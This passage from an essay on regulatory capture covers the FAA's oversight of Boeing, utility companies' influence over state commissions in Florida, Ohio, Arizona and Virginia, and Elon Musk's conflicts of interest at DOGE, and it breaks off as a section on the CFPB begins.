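In October 2024 the DOT Office of Inspector General published *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues*, an audit that Congress had requested. The auditors concluded that the FAA did not have enough information to judge the risks in Boeing's factories (FlightGlobal, *FAA lacks adequate method to oversee Boeing production issues*). Boeing had reported 34 allegations of undue pressure, and the FAA had not shown how it would resolve such allegations (Anchorage Daily News, *FAA's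 failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog*, 2024).

One of the audit's 16 recommendations was that the FAA set "specific and measurable criteria for Boeing to meet" before returning any delegated power. The agency agreed to do this by September 30, 2025. In April 2025, Cantwell asked the acting head of the FAA to send her any criteria already in place and to say whether Boeing had met the conditions attached to the 2022 renewal. In May, the FAA renewed Boeing's authorization for another three years.

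On September 26, 2025, four days before the deadline for the criteria, the FAA (2025) announced that Boeing could again certify some MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA issuing the certificates in alternate weeks from September 29. On July 17, 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could certify all MAX and 787 aircraft from July 20, because eight months of data had shown "comparable production quality findings" whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates.

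Neither announcement contains the criteria that the inspector general had recommended. The FAA described a thorough review and gave its conclusion, but did not state what result would have made it refuse. It may have used internal criteria, but outsiders cannot tell from the announcements whether Boeing met a standard set beforehand. An outside check matters because the FAA's staff had once before mistaken worsening quality for improvement.

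The alternating weeks were still a sensible test. Like the alternating bank examinations that Agarwal and colleagues studied, they had both sets of inspectors look at aircraft from the same production lines over the same period. If Boeing's unit had been much more lenient, the findings should have differed. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the findings and that its own powers depended on the result, so the test could not show how unit members would behave a few years later, with a large order to deliver and no FAA inspector checking the next week's aircraft.

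### Why delegate at all

The strongest reason for delegating is the amount of work. Boeing's chief engineer on the 787 said that certifying it had taken 200,000 hours. The 24 engineers in the FAA's Boeing office, each working 2,000 hours a year on nothing else, would have needed more than four years to do that, and they also had several other Boeing airliners to oversee. Boeing's engineers also know the aircraft better than anyone at the agency could. Regulators in other countries delegate for the same reasons.

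Delegation also has a good safety record. The FAA has relied on it for more than 50 years, and from 2010 to 2018 American airlines carried billions of passengers with one passenger death in an accident. This shows that flying can be very safe under delegation, but not that delegation made it safe. Pilot training, air traffic control and engines also improved, and much of the record comes from aircraft certified under the older system of individual designees. The House committee thought the record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

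The FAA argues that letting Boeing issue final certificates again frees its inspectors to spend more time on earlier stages of assembly, where they can find problems sooner. The Alaska Airlines accident supports that argument, provided that the inspectors are present at those stages.

Delegation is safest when the regulator can take the work back, because otherwise the company has little to fear from doing it badly. The FAA could take back the certification of finished aircraft because it had inspectors who could compare an aircraft with an approved design. Taking back design approval partway through a programme would be much harder, because it would need engineers who had followed the design for years. The international review team found that FAA engineers on the MAX may have lacked the insight they needed because they had not been involved enough.

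When a regulator delegates a task, its own specialists leave or fall out of practice, and delegating further tasks then looks more sensible. To prevent this, the agency has to keep paying people who can do work that the company already does, even when nothing is going wrong. Legislators looking for savings will find these jobs easy to cut.

The FAA could have permanently kept the job of issuing some final certificates, perhaps one week in eight. That would have kept its inspectors in practice and let it keep comparing their work with that of Boeing's inspectors. For design work, it could always keep a few difficult tasks in each specialty, and unit members could have a duty to report serious concerns directly to the FAA. The same protections would be useful wherever someone who checks a product for a regulator depends on its maker, as an outside evaluator of AI models may.

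## Choosing and removing the regulators: state utility commissions

An American electric utility answers mainly to a state commission of three to seven members, while Boeing answers to an agency whose safety organisation alone employs more than 7,000 people. On a five-member commission, three votes decide how much the utility may earn. A utility that dislikes its commission's decisions can try to change who sits on it, or persuade the legislature to limit the commission's powers.

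Commissions exist because most electric utilities are monopolies. Two companies would waste money by running separate power lines down the same street, so states usually let one company serve an area and have a commission control its prices. Georgia Power, for example, needs the Georgia commission's approval to raise its rates or build a power plant, according to WSB-TV's *Democrats claim victory in Public Service Commission races*. The Florida Public Service Commission's *2010 Annual Report* describes the job as balancing customers' need for affordable and reliable service against the company's need to stay financially sound, so commissioners are not supposed to keep prices as low as possible.

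In most states the governor appoints the commissioners. Legislators choose them in Virginia and South Carolina, and voters elect them in about ten states, including Arizona and Georgia.

### How a commission sets a company's profit

When a utility asks for higher rates, it submits its costs, and the commission's staff, consumer advocates and large industrial customers challenge them. The commissioners then vote. In simplified form, they are deciding this:

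permitted revenue = operating costs + (capital invested × permitted rate of return)

State utility commissioners judge whether each cost was reasonable, whether a new plant counts as capital, and what return investors need. Small changes in the return are worth a lot of money. In 2015 Dominion, Virginia's largest electric utility, earned 11.0 percent on its shareholders' capital, while the commission's most recently approved rate was 9.6 percent. The extra 1.4 percentage points came to about $106.7 million in revenue that year, or $7.6 million for each tenth of a point. That is only a few dollars a month for each customer, so the company has far more reason than any household to follow rate cases.

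Commissions are usually funded by charges on the utilities, which recover the cost from their customers. Ohio also has a separate office, the Consumers' Counsel, that represents households before the commission. A fee on utilities' earnings within the state funds the office, and the commission gets part of its money in a similar way, as the Ohio Consumers' Counsel (2021) told legislators. The office's fee costs a typical household less than a dollar a year. The legislature still decides how much the office may spend. The state collects only enough to match that appropriation and credits unspent money back to the utilities, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *Catalog of Budget Line Items* (2011). Fannie Mae's regulator had much the same arrangement before 2008.

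### Florida: four commissioners lose their seats

In 2009 Florida Power & Light (FPL) asked Florida's Public Service Commission for a $1.3 billion rate increase. While the request was pending, reports emerged of secret communications between commission staff and utility executives, and two commissioners then failed to win reappointment, according to Flanews' *New PSC Commissioners* (2010). Governor Charlie Crist filled their seats with David Klement and Benjamin Stevens. In January 2010 the commission refused almost all of FPL's increase and also turned down one for Progress Energy Florida.

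Within six months, four of the five commissioners had lost their seats or their chance of another term. On April 27 the state Senate refused to confirm Klement and Stevens. The commission's chairwoman, Nancy Argenziano, and Nathan Skop wanted second terms, which required approval from a nominating council chaired by a state senator. Florida Environments' *Argenziano, Skop ousted from Florida PSC* reported that on June 30 the council chose 18 other candidates to interview, with little discussion. "The whole thing is so bogus, it makes me want to vomit," Argenziano told Mayo (2010) in *After utility commission purge, is it time for consumer uprising?*.

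None of the four was dismissed, so removal protections like those that members of federal boards had until the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling would not have helped them. Legislators can reject an appointee, or pass over someone whose term is ending, without stating a cause.

Florida Power & Light (FPL) also tried to keep Skop off its cases for the rest of his term. In a September 2010 motion, it cited his 2002 layoff by a subsidiary of its parent company and his public comments after the council passed him over. Skop refused to withdraw, noting in the Florida Public Service Commission's *ORDER NO. PSC-10-0573-PCO-EI* (2010) that FPL had not alleged bias in any of the many cases he had heard before 2010. FPL went to court, then dropped the suit in January 2011 because his term had ended, according to Florida Environments' *Outgoing PSC commissioner raises concerns about agency*.

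Klement and Stevens believed that senators had promised the two utilities to punish the commissioners. The timing fits, but nobody has produced a document or sworn testimony like the evidence against Fannie Mae. Other motives were possible. Some members of the nominating council cited discord on the commission, and Florida Environments' *PSC members continue sparring despite new blood* describes commissioners accusing one another in public. The legislature was also feuding with Crist, who left the Republican Party that spring.

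Crist had also put pressure on the commissioners, in his case to vote against the increases. FlaglerLive reported that he implied he would probably not reappoint two of them unless they did. Skop denied that politics had affected his vote, and said that a later settlement with FPL affirmed the commission's decision "in all material aspects". If so, the company did not win back the money it had lost in January. It may have gained influence over the next commissioners, who knew what had happened to the last four, but that would be very hard to measure.

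### Ohio: a payment before an appointment

In 2019 FirstEnergy, an electricity company based in Akron, paid $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo, a lawyer and lobbyist. Shortly afterwards, Governor Mike DeWine made him chairman of the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio. Prosecutors say that in return Randazzo did the company favours, including helping to draft and advance House Bill 6, a law with a $1 billion bailout for two ageing nuclear plants affiliated with FirstEnergy (ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026)).

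The payment was one part of a $60 million scheme that ran mostly through the legislature. Larry Householder used FirstEnergy's money to become speaker of the Ohio House, elect his allies, pass the bill and then fight an attempt to repeal it. In March 2023 a federal jury convicted him and Matt Borges, a lobbyist and former state Republican chairman, of racketeering. Householder is serving 20 years, and Borges received five. An appeals court upheld both convictions in 2025, and in April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Householder's lawyer said Householder would go back to seeking a presidential pardon (Associated Press, 2026, *Supreme Court denies appeal of ex-Ohio House speaker’s and lobbyist’s convictions*). At that point, he and Borges were the only people who had served prison time over the scandal (Kowalski, *Supreme Court won’t hear appeal in Ohio utility bribery case*).

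FirstEnergy settled with federal prosecutors in 2021, agreeing to pay $230 million and admitting that it had paid Randazzo in return for official acts. In February 2024, Ohio charged Randazzo along with FirstEnergy's former chief executive, Chuck Jones, and its former chief lobbyist, Michael Dowling. Randazzo pleaded not guilty and died that April. A federal grand jury indicted Jones and Dowling in January 2025. Both deny wrongdoing.

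Their state trial ended on March 31, 2026, when the jury could not agree after nine days. Ohio's attorney general said that ten of the twelve jurors had favoured conviction, according to States Newsroom's *Utility executives reindicted on state bribery charges*. One juror told Signal Cleveland that the case "wasn't beyond a reasonable doubt". On June 4 a grand jury indicted the two men again, on 22 counts. In July a new attorney general, Andy Wilson, said he expected the retrial to begin in the fall, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *FirstEnergy Corruption Case Heads Back to Trial* (2026). As of June, the federal case had no trial date.

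The jurors had trouble deciding whether Randazzo was a public official when he took the money. The defence says he was not, and that the payment was for clients he represented and he stole it from them (WYSU's *Former FirstEnergy executives indicted again on public corruption charges after mistrial* (2026)). Jon Husted, then lieutenant governor, testified that Jones and Dowling were still pushing for someone else to become chairman. If he is right, FirstEnergy did not buy the post for Randazzo, though it had just paid millions to the man who became chairman.

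Bribery law is a poor safeguard here because prosecutors have to prove a bargain with someone who was not yet in office. Requiring nominees to disclose recent payments from regulated companies, and to stay out of those companies' cases, would not depend on such proof. The evidence of the company's intent is stronger in the Ohio case than in the Florida one because the Ohio company has admitted what its payment was for. Its motive is also clear, as prosecutors emphasised that Jones earned nearly $21 million in 2019, largely through stock, and the commission's decisions affected the stock price.

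### Arizona: secret spending on an election

In Arizona, voters choose the five members of the Corporation Commission, which regulates the state's largest electric utility, Arizona Public Service (APS). In the 2014 race, two groups reported spending $3.2 million to elect two Republicans, Tom Forese and Doug Little, who both won. The groups refused to name their donors, citing their status as "social welfare" organisations, and APS would neither confirm nor deny that it had donated.

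Bob Burns, another Republican on the commission, issued a subpoena to find out. His colleagues then voted to stop paying for his legal fight to enforce it. Forese, by then the chairman, thought Burns was obsessed with the matter, according to the Arizona Daily Star.

On March 29, 2019, under subpoenas from Burns and two other commissioners, APS released the records. Its parent company, Pinnacle West, had given $10.7 million to organisations that spent money on the 2014 race (Arizona Capitol Times, *APS admits spending millions in 2014 election of energy regulators*, 2019). Nearly $5.9 million went to the Arizona Free Enterprise Club and $3.5 million to Save Our Future Now. The $10.7 million was more than three times the spending the two groups had reported. Some of the company's money also helped a sitting commissioner's son in his campaign for secretary of state, according to Duda's *APS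 docs reveal it funded 2014 ‘dark money’ effort supporting commissioner’s son*.

The sum was small compared with what a utility can gain from a commission. For a company of Dominion's size, raising the permitted return by 0.14 percentage points would bring in an extra $10.7 million in one year.

The FBI and federal prosecutors investigated the 2014 election spending, and the FBI said in 2019 that its inquiry was still open. Pinnacle West said that none of the money came from ratepayers (KNAU). Opponents of an APS rate increase argued that Forese and Little could not constitutionally judge the company's case, because its presumed support for them made bias too likely.

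The records prove that the company tried to choose its regulators and hid the attempt, but not that it changed any vote. In the next election, in 2016, Pinnacle West openly gave $4.1 million to a committee backing three Republicans, Andy Tobin, Boyd Dunn and Burns himself, according to Utility Dive. Burns still went on pursuing the 2014 records, and Dunn signed one of the subpoenas that finally produced them, which is reason to doubt that the company's support changed votes. A utility's support may do more to help candidates who already agree with it than to change the views of those who don't.

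Secrecy also causes harm, because voters cannot discount an advertisement for a commissioner if they don't know that the utility paid for it. The same will be true of any industry that spends on elections, as AI companies now do.

### Virginia: a commission without reviews

Virginia's utilities changed what the state's commissioners could do without removing them. The State Corporation Commission used to review each large utility's earnings every two years and could order a refund or lower rates if a company had earned too much. In its last such review of Dominion, the commission found that the company had earned an average of about 10.89 percent in 2013 and 2014, against an authorised 10 percent, and ordered a $19.7 million refund (Augusta Free Press).

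By then the legislature had suspended the reviews. The Virginia General Assembly's *Bill Text* (2015) barred them for earnings from 2014 through 2017 at Appalachian Power and from 2015 through 2019 at Dominion. In exchange, the companies could not raise their base rates, the main part of customers' bills. Supporters said this would protect customers from cost increases, but the Virginia Poverty Law Center's *Electric Rate and Review Freeze* points out that other charges could still rise. Customers also benefited somewhat because Dominion had to write off $85 million in fuel costs and pay for storm repairs itself.

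In 2017 the commission reported that, without the suspension, Dominion would have owed its customers a refund of about $130 million for 2015 and 2016, and its 2018 rates could have fallen by $400 million or more, depending on the treatment of coal ash costs (Suderman, 2017). The public could learn this because the commission could still calculate and publish the companies' earnings, even though it could not act on them.

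Suderman wrote that Dominion "helped usher through" the law, and Canary Media's *Constitutional challenge over utility rates in Virginia begins this week* reports that both utilities successfully pushed for it. Large industrial customers challenged the law under the state constitution, but the Virginia Supreme Court upheld it, according to Utility Dive. The legislature later shortened the suspension, and the *Transitional Rate Period* section of the current Code of Virginia bars reviews only for earnings through 2016.

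This case comes close to Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. The companies wanted the change and worked for it, and it weakened the commission's control over their profits. The main argument against calling it capture is that elected legislators approved a public bargain, in which customers gave up possible refunds for stable rates. The commission's figures suggest that the bargain was bad for Dominion's customers, but legislators did not have those figures in 2015.

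### A smaller budget for the consumers' advocate

A utility can also benefit when its opponents in a rate case lose funding. In March 2011 Ohio's governor, John Kasich, proposed cutting the Consumers' Counsel's annual budget from $8.5 million to $4.1 million. Critics pointed out that the cut would not reduce the state's deficit, since a fee on utilities paid for the office. Kasich's spokeswoman replied that it was taxpayers' money whether one called it a fee or a tax (Associated Press' *Ohio gov seeks to halve utility watchdog funding*).

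The governor also argued that the office duplicated the work of the utilities commission, and critics thought it spent too much effort on lawsuits that did little for customers, as Gearino reported in *Watchdog about to lose bite*. But the Ohio Consumers' Counsel said in its *OCC Annual Report 2011* that one federal case had saved FirstEnergy's customers $135 million, enough to fund the office at its old budget for almost 16 years.

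The House tried to go further by restricting the positions the office could take, which the office called a "gag order", but the Senate's version dropped the restriction. The final budget gave the office $5.6 million in the first year and $4.1 million in the second, according to Innovation Ohio (2011). The head of the office, Janine Migden-Ostrander, resigned in September 2011 and accused Kasich and the House speaker of a "profound disinterest and disrespect" towards utility customers (Columbus Dispatch's *Ohio utility watchdog quits in face of budget cuts* (2011)).

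The lasting reduction was about a third, not the half that people often describe, because the legislature voted in 2012 to keep the budget at $5.6 million and the second cut never took effect. The office still lost 40 positions and its consumer call centre because of the reduction, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel (2013). Ten years after the cut, the office was still telling legislators that its funding was inadequate.

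Utilities clearly benefited, because they faced a weaker opponent and paid a smaller fee. But the proposal came from a governor who was cutting many budgets, and there is no evidence as direct as FirstEnergy's admission about Randazzo to show that a utility asked for it. The argument about duplication looks worse in hindsight, because it depends on the commission protecting customers without help, and eight years later the commission's chairman was a man FirstEnergy had just paid $4.3 million.

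### Elected and appointed commissioners

Companies can influence both elections and appointments, but the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate argued in 2003 that elections favour consumers. When a governor appoints the regulators, electricity prices are a small issue among many in the governor's election, so the governor can please the utilities without losing many votes. When voters elect the regulators, rates are the main issue. They compared American states over time and found lower electricity prices where voters elected commissioners.

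The result is not conclusive, because states seldom change their method, and those that elect commissioners may differ from other states in ways that also affect prices. Lower prices can also hurt customers later if the utility has to pay more to borrow. After Florida's commission rejected the Progress Energy increase in 2010, the credit rating agency Fitch put FPL on a watch list for a possible downgrade.

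Georgia shows that elections can check a utility commission, but slowly. The state's all-Republican commission approved six rate increases in three years, adding $43 a month to the average household's bill. Some of the increases may have been justified, since a utility's costs do rise. But Georgia had not held a commission election for five years, so voters could not respond at the polls until November 4, 2025. Alicia Johnson then beat the incumbent Tim Echols by 980,470 votes to 582,400, and Peter Hubbard beat Fitz Johnson by a similar margin, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Contest Results Comparison* (2025). They were the first Democrats to win a statewide election for state office in Georgia since 2006 (Amy, 2025).

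A year later, pro-industry groups spent more than $3 million supporting Josh Tolbert, the Republican candidate for an open seat. He lost to Shelia Edwards, Hubbard won again, and Democrats took the majority, as Swartz (2026) reported in *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights*. The Republicans lost even though Georgia Power had frozen its basic rates and lowered bills over the summer. Climate groups raised more than $2 million for Democratic candidates, so the industry's spending no longer went unopposed. Tricia Pridemore, the retiring Republican whose seat Edwards won, now works for a company that builds data centres, according to Sanders (2026) in *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait*.

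Outside groups also spent millions on commission races elsewhere in 2026, and Democrats won some of them in Republican states (Krugman, 2026, in *Blue Wave Trickled Down to Little-Known Utility Commissions*). A good year for Democrats generally contributed to some of these victories. Voters were also angry about costs they could see on their electricity bills every month. By contrast, Dominion's customers lost about $130 million in refunds that never appeared on a bill, and a household could easily have taken the frozen rate for good news.

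## Executives of regulated companies inside the government: Elon Musk and the Department of Government Efficiency

Utilities in Ohio and Arizona spent money to influence who would regulate them, but their executives stayed out of government. In 2025 Elon Musk took a White House post while still running the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He also controlled the brain implant company Neuralink, the tunnel builder The Boring Company, and the AI developer xAI, which bought the social network X that March. On the day Donald Trump took office, Musk and these companies faced at least 65 actual or potential actions by 11 federal agencies, according to *Calculating Risk* (2025), a memo by the Democratic minority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Musk had spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans, and Trump asked him to help shrink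 the government.

### What DOGE was and how it got in

On January 20, 2025, Trump signed an order that created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by renaming a White House technology office the U.S. DOGE Service and setting up a temporary organisation inside it, which ended on July 4, 2026. Despite its name, DOGE was not a department, since only Congress can create one. Each agency head had to appoint a DOGE team, normally a leader, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer. Under later orders, agencies had to prepare large layoffs and consult their team leaders about hiring. The Government Accountability Office's audit *DOGE* (2026) identified 206 people who held DOGE posts in the president's executive office up to January 2026. Many others worked only at the agencies.

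Musk was a senior adviser to the president and a special government employee, a status for temporary staff who may work no more than 130 days a year and can keep outside jobs. On February 17, in a lawsuit by Democratic state attorneys general, a White House official swore that Musk did not work for DOGE and had "no actual or formal authority to make government decisions himself", Fortune (2025) reported. Two days later, Trump called Musk DOGE's leader. A federal judge described Musk as "essentially a private citizen directing an organization that's not a federal agency", but declined to stop DOGE's work immediately.

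If the sworn statement is right, Musk only gave advice, and the agency heads and the government's personnel office made all the cuts. His name would not appear on any of the dismissals, whatever part he played in them.

DOGE's staff usually entered an agency as its employees or on loan from another part of the government. Eight of them held positions at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps data on the federal workforce. At the Treasury, a top official refused to give DOGE access to the payment systems that most agencies use, and eventually lost his job, according to Government Executive (2026). The Treasury then let one DOGE employee view, copy and print data from three of the systems. He had not completed the required security training. The bureau that runs the systems also mistakenly gave him temporary power to change data in one of them, though MeriTalk reports that GAO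 found no sign that he did.

The same employee sent another agency unencrypted payment data that may have exposed personal information on more than 350 people. A colleague could ask Treasury staff to show him any payment data, and the bureau could not say afterwards what he had seen. The Treasury's inspector general confirmed GAO's findings in June 2026, according to a letter describing these lapses that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published.

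The National Labor Relations Board, which had cases against both SpaceX and Tesla, also received DOGE detailees. But GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) found that the detailees did not use the board's computer systems between April 16 and July 25, 2025.

### The conflict-of-interest law

The main federal conflict-of-interest statute makes it a crime for an official, including a special government employee, to take part "personally and substantially" in an official matter in which the official has a financial interest. Interests held by a spouse, a minor child or a company the official helps to run also count. An official can comply by selling the asset, staying out of the matter (recusal) or getting a waiver. As House Oversight Democrats (2025) explained in a letter to the White House, a waiver requires the official to disclose the interest in full and obtain a decision in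 advance that it is too small or remote to affect the work.

Musk's stake in Tesla could hardly be called small, and the White House does not seem to have claimed that it was. Its press secretary said on February 3 that if Musk came across a conflict, "Elon will excuse himself". When NBC asked about a waiver, the White House counsel's office replied that it had nothing to disclose, although it had published one for another special government employee, the investor David Sacks (NBC Los Angeles). The Office of Government Ethics, which guides the ethics staff of other agencies, told GAO that it had received no waivers from the White House Office or DOGE that needed its review.

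Musk therefore decided for himself when he had a conflict. Richard Painter, the chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told Congress that special government employees who oversee contracts affecting their investments must sell those investments or leave. He added that Musk could file his financial disclosure privately, so the public could not check it (Roll Call's *Musk conflict complaints appear moot with Trump in charge* (2025)). In February Trump fired the director of the Office of Government Ethics. Its remaining officials asked the White House about Musk in March and April, considered the answers sufficient and closed the matter.

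Another weakness of the statute is that it applies only to "particular" matters, those that focus on specific people or an identifiable group such as one industry. An official who helped to fire the engineers investigating his own company would probably break it, but he might not if he advised every agency to dismiss its newest employees, even if those engineers were among them.

### Cuts at Musk's regulators

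The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards and can make manufacturers recall cars. In early 2025 it had eight open investigations into Tesla, many about its driver-assistance software, and it required Tesla to report crashes involving such systems. In February the agency confirmed that it had laid off 4 percent of its staff (Laing, 2025, *U.S. auto safety agency that’s probing Tesla cuts 4% of staff*). The layoffs included three of the seven specialists in automated driving, according to Xataka On's *Elon Musk Fired Self-Drive Car Safety Experts*.

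In addition to those dismissals, NHTSA offered buyouts. Senator Maria Cantwell later said that the agency had lost 25 percent of its employees and that its automation office had at one point been down to four people (Senate Commerce Committee). The agency had grown from about 600 employees to about 800 under Joe Biden, so losing a quarter would return it to about 600, but with far more automated cars on the road.

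The FDA decides whether Neuralink may test its implants in people and sell them. Over a weekend in mid-February 2025, the administration fired more than 1,000 FDA employees. They included about 20 in the office that reviews neurological devices, several of whom had worked on Neuralink, according to a Reuters story published by KSL, *FDA staff reviewing Elon Musk's Neuralink were included in employee firings*. The administration also dismissed Ross Segan, who oversaw device reviews. BioPharma Dive reported that an industry representative had heard the device centre lost 230 to 240 people in all.

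Within about a week, the FDA was asking fired staff to return. At least 11 of the device staff had received calls by February 23 (West Hawaii Today's *FDA asks fired scientists to return, including some reviewing Musk’s Neuralink* (2025)), and Reuters reported that the agency planned to rehire about 300 people in total. Some Neuralink reviewers returned, but nobody has published a full count.

The most important change at the FAA, which licenses SpaceX's launches, was the departure of its administrator, Michael Whitaker. In September 2024 the agency proposed fining SpaceX $633,009 for breaking the terms of its launch licences. Musk said SpaceX would sue and repeatedly called on Whitaker to resign. Whitaker left on the day of Trump's inauguration, though his term ran until 2028. DOGE staff arrived at headquarters in late February 2025 and reportedly told employees who hesitated over changes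 to the telecommunications systems that they would be reported to Musk. The agency also lost some staff in that month's dismissals. By late April it had announced nothing further about the fine.

Musk had an interest in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau because X was planning a payments service. On November 21, 2024, the bureau completed a rule that put large digital payment apps under its supervision. Six days later Musk posted "Delete CFPB", and in February 2025 the administration began trying to close the agency.

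### The Democrats' $2.37 billion estimate

In April 2025 the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations tried to put a price on what Musk might gain. They searched public records for federal actions that were still open, or that nobody had confirmed as closed, around the day Trump took office. They then looked up the penalties that each alleged violation could carry and added them up. They could price 40 of the 65 actions, for a total of $2.37 billion. Five of them account for about 90 percent of it:

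| Matter | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's claims about self-driving (criminal inquiry) | $1,192 million | Twice the $596 million in revenue that Tesla reported from the feature for 2024 |
| Racial harassment at Tesla's Fremont factory | $462 million | $300,000 for each of 1,540 Black workers |
| Neuralink's statements about product safety | $281 million | Everything it raised from investors in 2023, plus one penalty |
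| Musk's late disclosure of his Twitter shares | $150 million | The gain alleged by the Securities and Exchange Commission, plus one penalty |
| SpaceX's refusal to hire refugees | $46 million | $4,610 for each of 10,000 people hired |

The staff based the largest item on an inquiry that had produced no public charges in about three years, and they counted all of one year's revenue from the feature as proceeds of fraud. They used a single year because Tesla had not published figures for earlier ones, so a court that found fraud could have arrived at a larger sum. For the SpaceX item, the staff multiplied the penalty by the number of people the company hired, although the penalty applies to each person a company discriminates against.

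They called the total "credible" and "conservative", but said they had not considered the strength of the evidence or the likely outcome of any case. The figure leaves out legal fees, the 25 other actions and any new government contracts. It is best read as a rough total of what the agencies could have demanded if they had won every case. Estimating Musk's actual gain would require multiplying each amount by how much his position reduced the chance of having to pay it, which nobody knows. The chance did fall to zero for the SpaceX hiring case, which made up about 2 percent of the total, because the Justice Department dropped the case in February 2025 in a way that prevents it from being brought again.

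### Did Musk cause the cuts?

Musk had a motive to cut his regulators' staff. He had publicly attacked the FAA, the FDA and the consumer bureau in the months before he joined the government, and DOGE helped carry out the staff cuts. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that he had a conflict of interest at more than 70 percent of the agencies DOGE targeted (Beavers and Tanglis, in *Duplicitous Oligarch Grifting Endlessly*). That figure is weak evidence that DOGE chose agencies because they regulated him. His companies build cars, rockets, satellites, tunnels and medical devices and employ many thousands of people, so almost any list of large federal agencies would include many that regulate them. Stronger evidence would be that agencies with power over Musk suffered larger cuts than similar agencies without it.

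The available comparisons suggest that the administration went after agencies because it disliked their work, rather than because they regulated Musk's companies. The political scientist Adam Bonica found more layoffs at agencies that federal executives saw as liberal, while an agency's size made no difference (ZME Science). A policy brief from American University reports staff reductions of 92 percent at the foreign aid agency USAID and 46 percent at the federal student aid office, but 1 percent at the Department of Homeland Security. Neither USAID nor the student aid office was an important regulator of Musk's companies.

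The way staff were chosen for dismissal also explains much of what happened at NHTSA and the FDA. On February 13, 2025, the acting head of OPM told agencies to dismiss probationary employees, mostly recent hires who have little job protection (Wikipedia's *2025 United States federal mass layoffs*). NHTSA had only recently formed its automated-driving team, and several members were new to the government (Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency*), so the order would have hit that team hard even if nobody had designed it with Tesla in mind. NHTSA also dismissed researchers who studied impaired driving, according to the campaign group Kids and Car Safety.

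The layoffs at the FDA's device centre look even less like targeting. The office that reviews Neuralink lost at least 20 people, while the radiology office lost 17 and the office for eye, anaesthesia and respiratory devices lost 18 (RAPS). Officials denied singling out the Neuralink reviewers, The Debrief reported, and the quick rehiring is consistent with their denial.

The cuts may not have helped Musk's companies much either. Neuralink needs reviewers to approve its trials, as drug companies do. A Tesla manager called the loss of the automated-driving specialists "sheer madness", because Tesla needs national rules before it can expand its driverless cars (Ars Technica's *Car safety experts at NHTSA, which regulates Tesla, axed by DOGE*). But those specialists also helped the agency judge whether Tesla's software was safe, and a company under eight investigations might well accept slower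 rulemaking in return for weaker scrutiny.

The FAA case is harder to dismiss. Musk demanded that Whitaker resign, and Whitaker did. He may also have left because he expected the new president to replace him, and the public record does not establish his reasons.

Several enforcement decisions could likewise reflect either Musk's influence or the administration's own policy. The administration wanted to reduce immigration, so it had its own reasons to drop a case about SpaceX and refugees. The Labor Department ended an inquiry into discrimination at Tesla because Trump had revoked the order behind it, which also stopped similar inquiries into every other federal contractor. In March 2025 the department put Catherine Eschbach, a lawyer who had represented SpaceX, in charge of the office that had run those inquiries. Other enforcement continued. On January 31, 2025, the workplace safety agency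 fined Tesla $49,650 over the electrocution of a worker in Texas, and its 26 cases against the company were still open in April. NHTSA promised to "enforce the law on all manufacturers", and the transportation secretary said he would not protect Musk.

The case for capture is incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's test. Musk gained real influence over the staff of agencies that regulate his companies, and some of those agencies became weaker, but evidence that he used his influence to weaken them for his companies' benefit is missing. Because such evidence is so hard to get, conflict-of-interest laws keep officials away from decisions that affect their own money, whatever their motives. The White House left it to Musk to keep himself away from such decisions.

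### What investigators had established by late 2026

Congress had little say in this. DOGE cut the agencies' staff rather than their appropriations, much as Freeman and Jacobs would have predicted. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration's Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*, the public could not see where the cuts were made until OPM released data in January 2026. The data showed larger cuts overall than the president's budget had proposed, while Congress was writing spending bills that rejected most of his major proposed cuts.

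The courts mainly considered the president's power over staff. In May 2025 Judge Susan Illston ruled that Trump had exceeded his powers and barred further mass layoffs (Brookings), but on July 8 the Supreme Court let the administration go ahead with its plans. Neither decision dealt with Musk's conflicts of interest.

Inspectors general normally investigate conflicts of interest inside agencies. Trump fired 19 of them within days of taking office, including the one at the Agriculture Department, whose office was looking into Neuralink's experiments on animals. *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) describes cancelled reports and deleted web pages at the offices that remain. The Treasury audit of June 2026 shows that some of them still did critical work.

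That left GAO, which works for Congress. Its auditors asked 25 agencies about DOGE's staff, and ten had not answered by late July 2026. Nine agencies supplied records on 64 people, of whom 49 had completed ethics training and 38 had filed financial disclosures. Some of the others may have done so at another agency. The president's executive office supplied no disclosures or training records. GAO also sent Musk two letters through Tesla and received no reply, though both were signed for.

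Musk left the government in May 2025, and at least 128 of the 206 DOGE personnel had left their White House posts by January 2026. In December 2025 Neuralink hired David McMullen, who had directed the FDA office that reviews its devices (Bloomberg Government's *Neuralink Hires FDA Brain Chip Regulator to Lead Medical Affairs* (2025)). Regulated companies often hire officials from their regulators, and this practice does not depend on DOGE.

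The equivalent of Fannie Mae's files in this case would be DOGE's internal messages and any record of Musk's recusals. The administration says DOGE's documents are presidential records, which the president legally controls while in office.

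## Closing an agency from the inside: the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the limits of legal protection

Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency Elon Musk wanted to "delete", more protection from politics than most American regulators have. Congress created the bureau in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the subprime mortgage market collapsed, to police mortgages, credit cards, student loans and other consumer finance. The bureau has since returned more than $21 billion to consumers. In February 2025 its acting head told the staff to stop work. Since then, the bureau has survived largely because of court orders.

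### Money, a director and a list of duties

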